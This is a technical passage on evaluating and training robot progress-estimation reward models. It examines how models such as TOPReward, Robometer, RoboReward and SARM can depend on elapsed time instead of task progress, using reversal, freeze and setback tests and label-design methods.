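TOPReward-32B and Flora have almost the same VOC, but during reversed playback Flora's values fall while TOPReward-32B's tend to rise. The RoboReward models, which grade a video on a five-point scale, mostly do not respond to the reversal. With one demonstration of each task, seven other model versions had Cycle-VOCs from 0.60 to 0.94, most of them close to the model's VOC.

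Robometer handles reversal well but scores close to 0 on Memory-VOC, where similar scenes recur, which shows why a model shouldn't ignore the past altogether. GPT-6.1 Sol and Flora do well on both tests. A high Memory-VOC score alone doesn't show that a model remembers what the robot has done, because a model that tracked only elapsed time would again score 1.

### What reversal can miss

A model can have a perfect Cycle-VOC even if its value includes a time bonus. Suppose the value rises by 1 for each step of progress and by $\kappa$ for each step of playback. It then changes by $1+\kappa$ per step in the forward half and by $\kappa-1$ per step in the backward half. With $\kappa = 0.5$, it rises by 1.5 per step and then falls by 0.5 per step, so the order is correct in both halves and Cycle-VOC is 1. The score drops only when $\kappa$ reaches 1, where the time bonus equals the response to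 progress.

The same video can reveal the size of the bonus, because it shows every frame twice. If playback reverses at step $M$, the frame from step $t$ returns at step $2M-t$. The state in the picture is the same, so in this example the value $v$ differs only by the time bonus:

$$v(2M-t) - v(t) = 2\kappa(M-t).$$

For example, suppose playback reverses at step 100, and the frame from step 60 scores 0.50 the first time and 0.58 when it reappears at step 140. The model has added 0.08 over 80 steps, or 0.001 per step. Cycle-VOC uses only ranks, so it discards this information. The comparison is unsuitable for tasks where earlier events should affect the value, such as a robot having to press a button three times.

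Reversal also can't detect a time cue inside the picture. When a Breakout game runs backwards, the bricks return, so a network that uses missing bricks as a clock lowers its values just as a network that rewards breaking bricks would. An on-screen timer would run backwards too. A network that scores one image at a time gives each frame the same value in both directions, so its scores for the two halves always match. LIV, which compares a single image with the task description, has identical scores for this reason. Cycle-VOC therefore tests only whether a model tracks time by the video's length or a frame's position in it.

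### Whether reversed video is a fair test

One objection is that reversed video is unnatural, so a sound model might fail the test. For example, a model trained on real events might respond unpredictably to water flowing up into a jug. Liu and colleagues describe reversal as a controlled diagnostic and accept that a robot might be unable to carry out the reversed actions.

For some tasks, the reversal test also has the wrong expected answer. A reversed video of a robot pressing a button three times looks like three more presses. A model that counts presses should keep its estimate at complete, or perhaps detect that the robot has pressed too often, but the correct answer under the test is for progress to fall back to zero.

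The objection that reversed video is strange input is weaker for tasks such as loading a rack, where the reversed video resembles a robot taking plates out. Strange input could make a model's values erratic or leave them unchanged, but it explains less convincingly why TOPReward-32B's values steadily tend to rise. The high scores of several general-purpose models also show that some models can interpret reversed video. Engineers could largely avoid the problem by recording a robot actually unloading the rack.

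A more serious concern is that a model can pass these checks without recognising real setbacks. Robometer's training included rewound videos, which may explain its Cycle-VOC of 0.89. But when a robot in the same benchmark made a mistake, Robometer's values fell in only 49% to 57% of cases, depending on the set of videos. Liang and colleagues give a reason to expect this difference: rewinding teaches a model to score backward playback lower, but real mistakes, such as dropping an object, occur in forward playback.

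### Predicting "rising" every time

Liang and colleagues instead tested models on the setbacks of real robots. They labelled which task conditions held at each moment and withdrew credit when the robot undid its own work. Sampling the videos once per second gave 17,381 changes in task state, of which 1,702 were decreases. For each change, they checked whether the model's output moved in the same direction. An unchanged output did not count as correct.

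Their main score was Macro-F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of a model's predictions that are correct, and recall, the share of real cases it finds. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for rises and the F1 for falls, so the rare falls count as much as the common rises.

A predictor that always predicts "rising" is right in 90.2% of cases. Its F1 is 0.948 for rises and 0 for falls, so its Macro-F1 is 0.474. This is higher than the scores of 9 of the 18 specialised single-camera models, including TOPReward (0.437) and RoboReward (0.241).

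This baseline is a low bar. Randomly guessing "falling" 9.8% of the time, without using the video, would give an expected Macro-F1 of about 0.50, and only seven of the 18 models beat that. A predictor that always outputs "falling" would get an F1 of 0.178 for falls, and five of the models scored lower.

VOC gave little indication of which models would recognise falls. RoboReward had a VOC of 0.807 but an F1 for falls of 0.072, the lowest among the specialised models. In 52 of the 153 possible pairs of specialised models, the model with the higher VOC had the lower F1 for falls. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting elapsed time and the always-rising predictor as baselines alongside any measure of progress, with a separate column for falls.

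They also tested whether models withdraw credit for an achievement that the robot later loses. A model that often predicts falls will catch some of these losses by chance, so they compared the share each model caught with how often it predicted a fall overall. Robometer caught 55% of the losses, 40 percentage points above its overall rate. An 8-billion-parameter preview of Robo-Dopamine 2.0 caught 68%, 35 points above its rate. VLAC-Cut had the best F1 for falls among these models but caught only 15%, 6 points above its rate. RoboReward caught none.

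The test included 66 such losses from seven episodes, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Most of the other falls came at the end of a failed attempt (863) or after the robot dropped or failed to release something (704). A model can handle those well and still keep giving credit for work the robot has undone.

In one episode, a robot trying to put books back on a shelf knocked the shelf over after 19.6 seconds, which reduced true progress to zero. Liang and colleagues plotted the outputs of nine models. The outputs of five dropped to 0.05 or below, while those of PRIMO-R1 and VLAC-Cut ended higher than before the accident.

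Liang and colleagues looked at 131 episodes that included a setback or ended before the task was complete. For 17 of 27 models, the output correlated better with elapsed time than with the task state in most of these episodes. This was true of Robometer in 75% of the episodes, despite its high Cycle-VOC. The differences in correlation were small, with a median of no more than 0.05 for any model, because time and task state still rose together for much of each episode.

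### Longer videos in TOPReward

*TOPReward* is a difficult case because it scores longer and longer opening stretches of a video, so the length of its input rises with elapsed time. The model reads a statement that the robot completes the task, and the score is the log probability that its next word is "True":

$$r_t = \log p(\text{True} \mid \text{first } t \text{ frames, task}).$$

With an 8-billion-parameter model, this score had a VOC of 0.942 on 497 successful episodes. The score could rise because the robot is finishing the task, because a longer video looks more like a finished attempt, or both.

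One experiment tests whether the score depends on the instruction by scoring the complete video of one task with the correct instruction and with those for other tasks. The video's length is the same each time, so it can't explain any difference between the scores. This helps show that the model relates the video to the instruction.

However, the check can't show that length has no effect. Suppose the score is the sum of a term for how well the video matches the instruction and a bonus for the video's length. The bonus is the same for every instruction, so it cancels when instructions are compared, just as a time bonus cancels in a time-matched pair. Length could still cause most of the rise in score within an episode. Similarly, *TOPReward* claims that its reward is "not explained by time index alone", which could be true even if time had a large effect.

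In the tests by Liu and colleagues, longer stretches of video generally contained more frames, at about two per second, even without written timestamps. The 32-billion-parameter version's backward score of −0.43 therefore suggests that the growing length, or the amount of activity in the video, raised its values.

The same result shows that TOPReward responds to more than elapsed time, since a clock would score −1. When Liu and colleagues used different robots, the larger version's Cycle-VOC rose from 0.25 to 0.54, which gives a backward score of about +0.15. Liang and colleagues found that the smaller version predicted a fall in 44% of cases where progress was rising, which a clock would never do. Those predictions were mostly noise, as its F1 for falls was only 0.182.

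The final scores, which are used to compare complete videos, also separate success from failure only modestly. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a successful episode outscored an unsuccessful one 67% of the time with the smaller model and 60% with the larger one, compared with 51% for the straight line.

A more direct control would vary the video's length while the state stays the same. Engineers could add footage of the robot standing idle next to a rack with two plates and record how much the score rises. They could also sample the same number of frames from every stretch of video. Robometer and RynnValue already receive eight frames regardless of the stretch's length, although wider gaps between frames could still reveal that length. If TOPReward's VOC stayed high under both changes, prefix length would be an unlikely explanation.

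### Shuffled and frozen episodes

Reversing a video makes the playback order the exact opposite of the original order. Shuffling makes the two orders roughly independent, so engineers can measure how the model's output correlates with each one separately. If the model relies on a frame's position in the video, its output has a correlation of 1 with the playback order and about 0 with the original order. These values are swapped if the model reads the state from each frame.

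A single shuffle can be misleading. With 17 frames, the rank correlation between a random order and the original has a standard deviation of 0.25, so it is better to average the results over many shuffles. Shuffling also destroys information about repeated actions, which is a drawback of Generative Value Learning.

Liang and colleagues tested Gemini 3.8 Flash with that method and with frames in chronological order. Its VOC was 0.788 with shuffled frames and 0.891 with ordered ones. Part of the difference may come from a tendency to give later frames higher values, but the prompts also differed. With shuffled frames, the model lowered its estimate more often but less accurately. It found 42% of falls, compared with 20% with ordered frames, but only 17% of the falls it predicted were real, compared with 69%.

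Freezing an episode lets time pass without further progress. If the model's value rises while the robot stands idle, the increase can't come from progress. Real idle footage is better than copies of one frame, because software may handle exact copies as a special case. For example, the code Liu and colleagues used for VLAC returns 0 when it compares two identical states.

Models that compare only neighbouring frames need this check as well. VLAC estimates the change in progress $\delta$ between two frames and adds it up with the rule

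$$u_i = u_{i-1} + (1-u_{i-1})\,\delta_i.$$

If such a model wrongly assigned a gain of 0.02 to each idle pair, its total would rise from 0 to 0.64 after 50 pairs. The running total would track elapsed time even though no single comparison contains it.

Hiding the task from the camera gives a similar test, since any rise the model reports can't come from visible progress. Liang and colleagues tested seven general-purpose models on 22 videos in which the camera showed no evidence of the task. When comparing neighbouring frames, six of the models predicted a rise in 55% to 99% of cases. The prompt labelled the frames "before" and "after" and required a choice between better and worse, with no option for "can't tell". When the same models scored all the frames of a video together, their values stayed nearly constant, with rises in at most 7.2% of cases. A bias towards rating later frames as better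 may therefore affect a model's answer mainly when the question forces it to guess.

### Idle players in Atari games

Researchers used simpler versions of these checks before progress models became common. The 2020 Bayesian REX experiments included an early form of the freeze test, in which the player stayed idle. In Beam Rider, an idle player had a higher predicted return than a competent one, but only because its game lasted far longer.

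Engineers can distinguish a time bonus from a constant reward per step by plotting the reward at each step of an idle episode. Both can produce a high return in a long game. An average of 0.001 per step could come from a reward that is always 0.001 or from one that rises from 0 to 0.002, and only the second depends on elapsed time.

The result also depends on what keeps changing on the screen while the player does nothing. A countdown keeps running, so idle play would expose a network that rewards the countdown. A network that estimates time from the bricks in Breakout would pass the test, because an idle player doesn't break any.

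### Edited scenes and saliency maps

Editing the picture can isolate such a cue. Michaud, Gleave and Russell used hand-made inputs of this kind in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), along with saliency maps. A counterfactual input shows what a scene would have looked like if one thing had been different. To test the cooking robot's reward for a dependence on empty packets, engineers could edit images so that the amount of food cooked and the number of packets vary separately. A network might give the following rewards:

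| | Few packets | Many packets |
|---|---|---|
| Meal barely started | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Meal nearly finished | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Here, the packets add 0.5 to the reward, while the cooking adds only 0.1. Ordinary recordings would mostly contain the top-left and bottom-right scenes, which are consistent with a reward for either the packets or the cooking. The edited images have to look realistic, because a network may otherwise respond to signs of editing instead of the packets. Some cues, such as the bricks in Breakout, can't vary separately from the achievement.

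A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect the network's output, often by calculating how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. It can point to a cue that nobody thought to test. If a map of the cooking scene highlights the packets and not the pan, the reward probably needs further checking.

Saliency maps suggest causes but do not establish them. A highlighted brick wall in Breakout shows that the network is sensitive to the bricks, but not whether it uses them to estimate time or to measure success. The maps also reflect only the effect of small changes to one image. If the reward has levelled off because the worktop is already full of packets, the map may show nothing there, even though removing all the packets would sharply lower the reward. Engineers can find out whether the packets affect the reward in a particular scene by removing them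 from the image and running the network again.

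## Ways to weaken the dependence on time during training

To make a reward depend less on elapsed time, engineers can change the pairs they compare, the recordings they train on, the labels or the network's inputs. Most published methods keep time labels in some form and limit their influence, so the experiments rarely show how a reward trained without time labels would behave.

### Changing the pairs

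The easiest change is to include comparisons in which the better segment comes earlier. Suppose a fast robot has three plates in the rack at step 300 and a slow one has two at step 450. A reward of 0.5 per plate plus a time bonus ranks these moments correctly only if the bonus is below 0.5/150, or about 0.0033 per step. A larger bonus ranks the slow robot higher and raises the loss. Pairs like this limit the bonus but may not eliminate it.

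Training on ties between clips from different times penalizes a reward model for depending on elapsed time. If a robot stands idle beside a half-full rack, a rater should judge a 50-step clip from step 250 and another from step 450 equally good. If the model adds a bonus that grows by 0.001 each step, the later clip's return is 10 higher, and the loss on the tie is 5.0 instead of its minimum of 0.69. A steadily rising bonus can reach that minimum only if its slope is zero. These ties matter for a network that receives the whole video so far, but not for one that sees a single image at a time, since it gives identical images identical scores anyway.

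Engineers need to train on comparisons across different times as well as on time-matched pairs. A time bonus cancels within a time-matched pair, so these pairs neither teach the network a bonus nor penalise one it has already learned, for instance from earlier training on time labels.

Engineers also have to choose those comparisons carefully. Suppose the later segment wins 90% of the time, and they discard pairs it won until it wins only half of those that remain. If the labels are as noisy as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, this selection lowers the log-odds of a win for the later segment by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, in the remaining pairs. The network can fit that shift by penalising late moments, so its reward would still depend on time. Choosing segments by episode and start time before anyone labels them avoids this problem. It is natural to pair an early segment from a good episode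 with a late segment from a poor one, but the pair needs its own label rather than one copied from the ranking of the episodes. These points are derived from the loss function, not from experiments.

### Adding failures and unfinished attempts

Most robot datasets contain mostly successful demonstrations, in which a late frame is nearly always a good one. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) turns such successes into failures in two ways. Its models grade a whole video from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). The first technique clips a successful video at an early, middle or late point and gives it a lower grade. The second keeps the whole video but changes the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot might get a middling grade if the instruction was to put the pepper on a shelf, and the lowest grade if it was to clean the pot.

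Among clipped videos of one task, the shorter ones have lower grades, so a network could predict the grade from the video's length. Relabelling discourages this shortcut because a relabelled video runs to its end and still gets a low grade.

Lee and colleagues removed the techniques in turn when training their 4-billion-parameter model. The errors below are average distances from the correct grade. RoboArena is the part of the benchmark in which robots failed naturally and people scored the results.

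| Training data | Error on the whole benchmark | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelled and clipped videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Relabelled videos only | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Neither | 1.450 | 0.797 |

The gains on the whole benchmark are large, but the benchmark contains relabelled and clipped videos. On natural failures, the techniques made almost no difference. The experiment also had no version with clipping but without relabelling, which could have shown whether clipping teaches the network to measure length. It therefore doesn't isolate the effect on time dependence. The finished models barely respond to reversed video and are poor at detecting falls in progress, although Liang and colleagues found that the models filter completed episodes well.

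*Robometer* keeps normalised time as the label for expert demonstrations and adds comparisons between trajectories. Some pairs compare a success with a real failure, and the failure needs no progress labels. Others use a video of the wrong task or a rewound video. Both trajectories in a pair have eight frames, so that the network can't use length as a sign of quality.

An ablation on robots in unfamiliar scenes tests what the comparisons contribute by scoring how well the final rewards rank failed, suboptimal and successful attempts at the same task. The score is Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for an unrelated one.

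| Training | Correlation with time on successes | Ranking score | Final reward of successes minus failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The correlation with time barely changes while the ranking score doubles, so a test on successful videos alone would not have detected the improvement. A model that only counted frames would give every eight-frame video the same final reward and get a ranking score of 0, so even the first version was doing more than counting frames. But the ranking score depends only on final rewards, so it doesn't measure whether the reward falls when something goes wrong. All three versions also used time labels, and the comparison doesn't measure the effect of fixing the number of frames.

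Engineers can create training examples of falling progress by rewinding video of any demonstration. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a model that tracks progress in folding T-shirts. On held-out demonstrations, the model's squared error was 0.009 with rewound video in the training data and 0.008 without it. On 36 recordings of a robot policy, the model correctly sorted 35 into successes, partial successes and failures when trained with rewound video, and 30 when trained without it. Chen and colleagues report that the model trained without rewound video became too optimistic and failed to recognise setbacks.

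One would expect this contrast if rewinding weakened a reliance on time, since failed runs can expose that reliance but steady demonstrations can't. However, the difference is only five recordings and could be due to chance. Nie and colleagues also point out that rewound footage can't contain a kind of failure that never occurred in the demonstrations.

### Changing the labels

Chen and colleagues also replaced the time labels. When they used frame position as the label, the same fully flattened shirt could have a progress value anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on how long the flattening took. In SARM, annotators mark where each stage of the task begins and ends. Each stage $k$ then receives a fixed share $\bar\alpha_k$ of the progress scale, equal to its average share of the demonstrations' length. A frame at time $t$ in a stage that runs from $s_k$ to $e_k$ has the label

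$$y_t = P_{k-1} + \bar\alpha_k\,\frac{t-s_k}{e_k-s_k},$$

where $P_{k-1}$ is the total share of the earlier stages.

One of the two operators who load four plates pauses for 200 frames after the second plate. If each plate is a stage, each stage takes up 0.25 of the video without the pause, while the stages take up 0.17, 0.17, 0.50 and 0.17 of the video with it. Averaging across the two videos gives shares of 0.21, 0.21, 0.375 and 0.21. The label when the second plate goes in is now 0.42 in both videos, instead of 0.50 in one and 0.33 in the other. But the pause belongs to the third stage, where the label still rises with elapsed time, so it goes from 0.42 to 0.67 while the operator does nothing.

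Stage labels therefore stop timing errors from spreading across the episode, but within a stage the labels still depend on time. The labels also never decrease, because Chen and colleagues excluded demonstrations that contained mistakes. They rely on rewound video for examples of decreasing progress. The main drawback is that people have to segment every training video, using a list of stages that someone designed for the task.

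SARM classified 35 of the 36 policy recordings correctly, compared with 27 for ReWiND, an earlier model trained on frame position. No ablation isolates the effect of SARM's stage labels, and the two models also differ in structure, because SARM first predicts the stage and then uses that prediction to estimate progress within it.

Retry-supervised value learning, introduced by Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, adds labels where time is most misleading. An annotator marks one moment in each retry, when the operator begins to correct a mistake. The method assumes that value falls as the robot approaches that moment and recovers afterwards. It trains on four kinds of pairs in equal numbers:

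- a moment before the mistake is better than one near the retry
- of two moments before the retry, the earlier is better
- a moment after the recovery is better than one near the retry
- of two moments after the retry, the later is better

The earlier moment is better in the first two kinds of pair and the later moment is better in the last two, so elapsed time predicts exactly half of these labels. Pairs further from the marked moment count for less in the loss, because the boundaries of a mistake are uncertain. Frames outside these windows keep their normalised-time labels.

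Qin and colleagues tested the method on four real-robot tasks, with 30 training videos and 20 test videos for each. The first row of the table is derived, and the other rows are their measurements. The last two columns show how often the model scored the retry below a moment before the mistake and below a moment after the recovery, respectively.

| Model | VOC on clean successes | Before the mistake above retry | After recovery above retry |
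|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time alone (derived) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Robometer | 0.994 | 0.086 | 0.828 |
| Labels based on steps to success | 0.985 | 0.296 | 0.854 |
| Time labels with drops inserted by hand | 0.994 | 0.486 | 0.742 |
| Retry pairs without time or outcome labels | 0.929 | 0.789 | 0.959 |
| Retry pairs with time and outcome labels | 0.987 | 0.740 | 0.967 |

The column for moments before the mistake is the most informative, because ranking by elapsed time always gets those comparisons wrong. Robometer does nearly as badly as elapsed time there, even though its training included rewound videos. The model with labels based on steps to success started from the same network as the full method and used the same training settings, so the rise from 0.296 to 0.740 is good evidence that retry labels weaken the dependence on time. Inserting drops into the time labels helped less,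 perhaps because the size of each drop was a guess, whereas a comparison label needs only the direction of the change.

Dropping the time and outcome labels made the model slightly more sensitive to mistakes (0.789 against 0.740). It also lowered VOC from 0.987 to 0.929 and made the model slightly worse at separating successful from failed videos. But every trainable model in this experiment started from Robometer, which had already learned from time labels, so those labels still influenced the version trained without them.

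The retry labels also helped a robot learn from imperfect demonstrations. Qin and colleagues used each value model to give more weight to the useful parts of the demonstrations. Over 80 trials, the robot succeeded 64 times with values from the full method and 50 times with values from the steps-to-success model. They acknowledge that the approach is limited because value may not fall and recover around every correction. An operator may retry to explore, or a correction may fail.

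The method of Nie and colleagues, Event2Reward, covers more kinds of events. Annotators mark stalls, setbacks and recoveries and choose a reference moment for each. The loss then penalises predictions that violate the relation between the moments. For a setback followed by a recovery, the penalty on a moment $t$ during the setback is

$$\big[\,p_t - \min(p_a, p_r) + m\,\big]_+^2,$$

where $p_t$ is the predicted progress, $p_a$ and $p_r$ are the predictions before the setback and after the recovery, and $m$ is a margin. The brackets with the plus sign turn negative values into zero. If the predictions are 0.60 before, 0.58 during and 0.65 after, and the margin is 0.05, the penalty is 0.03², or 0.0009. It disappears once the prediction during the setback falls to 0.55.

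The main ablation compared agents' average success rates over training on four simulated tasks with each version of the reward. The average was 19.6% with time labels alone, 19.4% with added preferences between whole trajectories, and 36.7% with added relations between moments. Adding the relations also added recordings to the training data, so Nie and colleagues trained another version on the same mixture of data without the relation loss. Agents using that version averaged 19.1%, so the improvement came from the relations rather than the extra recordings.

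Whole-trajectory preferences are a sensible comparison for a reward based on changes in progress. A failed run may contain useful work, and a successful one may contain setbacks, so a preference between the two doesn't show which steps deserve credit.

A version trained further on relations alone did worse in reinforcement learning than the combined version on all four tasks. Yet it satisfied the annotated relations in videos with setbacks at the highest rate, 58.9%, compared with 54.5% for the combined version and 41.6% for the version trained on time labels alone. Its weakness was the small scale of its predictions, which varied by only 0.0021 within a typical video, compared with 0.51 for the combined version. Because the agent's extra reward is the change in predicted progress, the agent received almost no signal.

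The form of the loss suggests why the outputs shrank. The penalties for setbacks and for failures to advance lower a prediction, but the training procedure prevents them from raising the prediction for the reference moment. Without time labels, little keeps the scale of the outputs from collapsing towards zero. Nie and colleagues did not rescale the outputs before training the agents. Multiplying the outputs by about 240 would have matched the range of the combined version, though it would also have amplified any noise. The poor result therefore shows that this training method needs something to set the scale, but it doesn't show that elapsed time is necessary. Labelling the start 0 and verified completion 1 might be enough.

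For each new real-robot task, marking events in five imperfect recordings took about a minute. The general model took far more work because people inspected roughly 100,000 recordings and annotated every one they kept.

### Changing what the network can see

A network can also learn to infer time from the positions of frames in its input, and RynnValue uses three measures against this. Random temporal sampling varies the gaps between frames, so the fifth frame, for example, has no fixed place in the episode. Shuffling breaks the link between a frame's position in the input and its time. Isolated value attention restricts the information used for each estimate, which is meant to keep the network from fitting a smooth curve through all the estimates.

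These measures don't change the label, which is still the time left until completion. A network can still use anything in the picture that changes with time, such as a growing pile of empty packets. In tests by Liu and colleagues, RynnValue's values fell reliably during reversed playback but tracked progress poorly when similar scenes recurred. One would expect this pattern from a model that interprets individual frames well but makes little use of their order. The tests scored the complete model, however, so they don't isolate the effect of any of the three measures.

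SARM has a simpler safeguard, taken from ReWiND. The network receives a position marker only for the first frame, so it can identify the start of the sequence but gets no explicit position for later frames. The published ablations of SARM keep this marker, so the safeguard's effect on time dependence is also unknown.

TimeRewarder trains a network to predict the signed temporal distance between two frames of an expert video, positive if the second frame came later and negative if it came earlier. The reward for a step is the predicted distance from one observation to the next. Neighbouring frames in the expert video are always one step apart, so perfect predictions would give every step in that video the same reward, just as the change in a step counter would.

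The learned reward differs from a step counter once the agent stops acting like the expert. If training includes every pair in both orders and minimises squared error, the positive and negative labels for two identical images average to zero. A robot that stands still therefore receives no reward, whereas a step counter would keep rewarding it. If a robot takes a plate out of the rack, the two frames look like an expert's frames in reverse order, and the reward is negative. A robot that works twice as fast as the expert receives roughly the same total reward in half the steps.

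TimeRewarder therefore removes the running clock but still measures progress by time, as how much later a scene would appear in an expert's video. A stage that takes experts a long time still earns a large share of the reward, even if it matters little. Opening extra packets would still look like progress if packets accumulate in the demonstrations. These conclusions assume that the network learns its labels well. VLAC, which also learns signed differences from the time between frames, responded only weakly to reversed playback, so a signed label does not guarantee that a trained model will recognise lost progress.

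### What removing time can cost

Elapsed time sometimes provides information that the current image lacks. When a robot has to press a button three times, the correct progress values after the presses are 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If the scene looks identical after each press, a model that receives only the current image has to output the same value each time. The value that minimizes squared error is 2/3, which is off by 0.22 on average. Predicting progress from elapsed time would be much more accurate on demonstrations with a steady rhythm. TimeRewarder would have trouble here too, because it would predict a distance of zero between the identical scenes.

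Elapsed time can be part of the task. If a robot has to hold two glued parts together for a minute, it makes progress while nothing visible changes. A reward model trained to treat every still scene as a stall would learn the wrong reward for this task.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, tested whether a longer image history reduces error on a parcel-handling task. Three versions of their model each received four sets of camera images, including the current one, with the oldest set taken 3, 30 or 90 frames earlier. The average error fell from 1.49% of the task to 1.20% and then 1.14% as the history grew longer. Since the number of image sets stayed the same, the improvement came from how far back they reached. A version with a continuously updated memory had an average error of 1.10%.

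This result is evidence that history helps, but not necessarily that remembering events does. Only one of the 196 test episodes contained a mistake, so the error could have fallen because the model tracked time better, not because it had a better record of what the robot had done. The memory also receives the number of frames between updates, which directly indicates elapsed time. A test with long, random pauses would distinguish the two explanations.

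Wang and colleagues also tried representing history with the model's previous estimate instead of a timer. Their model outputs a probability for each level of progress. If an image fits two stages equally well, say 0.2 and 0.8, the average is 0.5, which matches neither. The model instead picks the plausible level closest to its last estimate. On a bottle-scanning task where 25 of 120 test episodes contained mistakes, this gave an error of 3.3%, compared with 6.0% for the median of the distribution. On the parcel task, which had almost no mistakes, the median was very slightly better.

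Remembering the last estimate may not always be the best solution. SARM, trained on the same labels, had a slightly larger error on the bottle task (3.5%) but put moments in the right order more consistently, with a rank correlation of 0.978 against 0.959. An estimate that depends on the previous one can also carry a mistake forward.

For tasks with recurring scenes, engineers should therefore keep the history but make its timing an unreliable guide to progress. They could add idle stretches of varying length to the training videos and hold the progress label constant during each one. World Value Models, a method that both Nie and Liang and their colleagues describe, similarly repeats frames to create stalls. After the second button press, the label would stay at 2/3 whether the robot waited one second or twenty. A network could then fit the labels only by keeping track of the presses. The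 glue task would need different labels, which rise while the robot holds the parts together.
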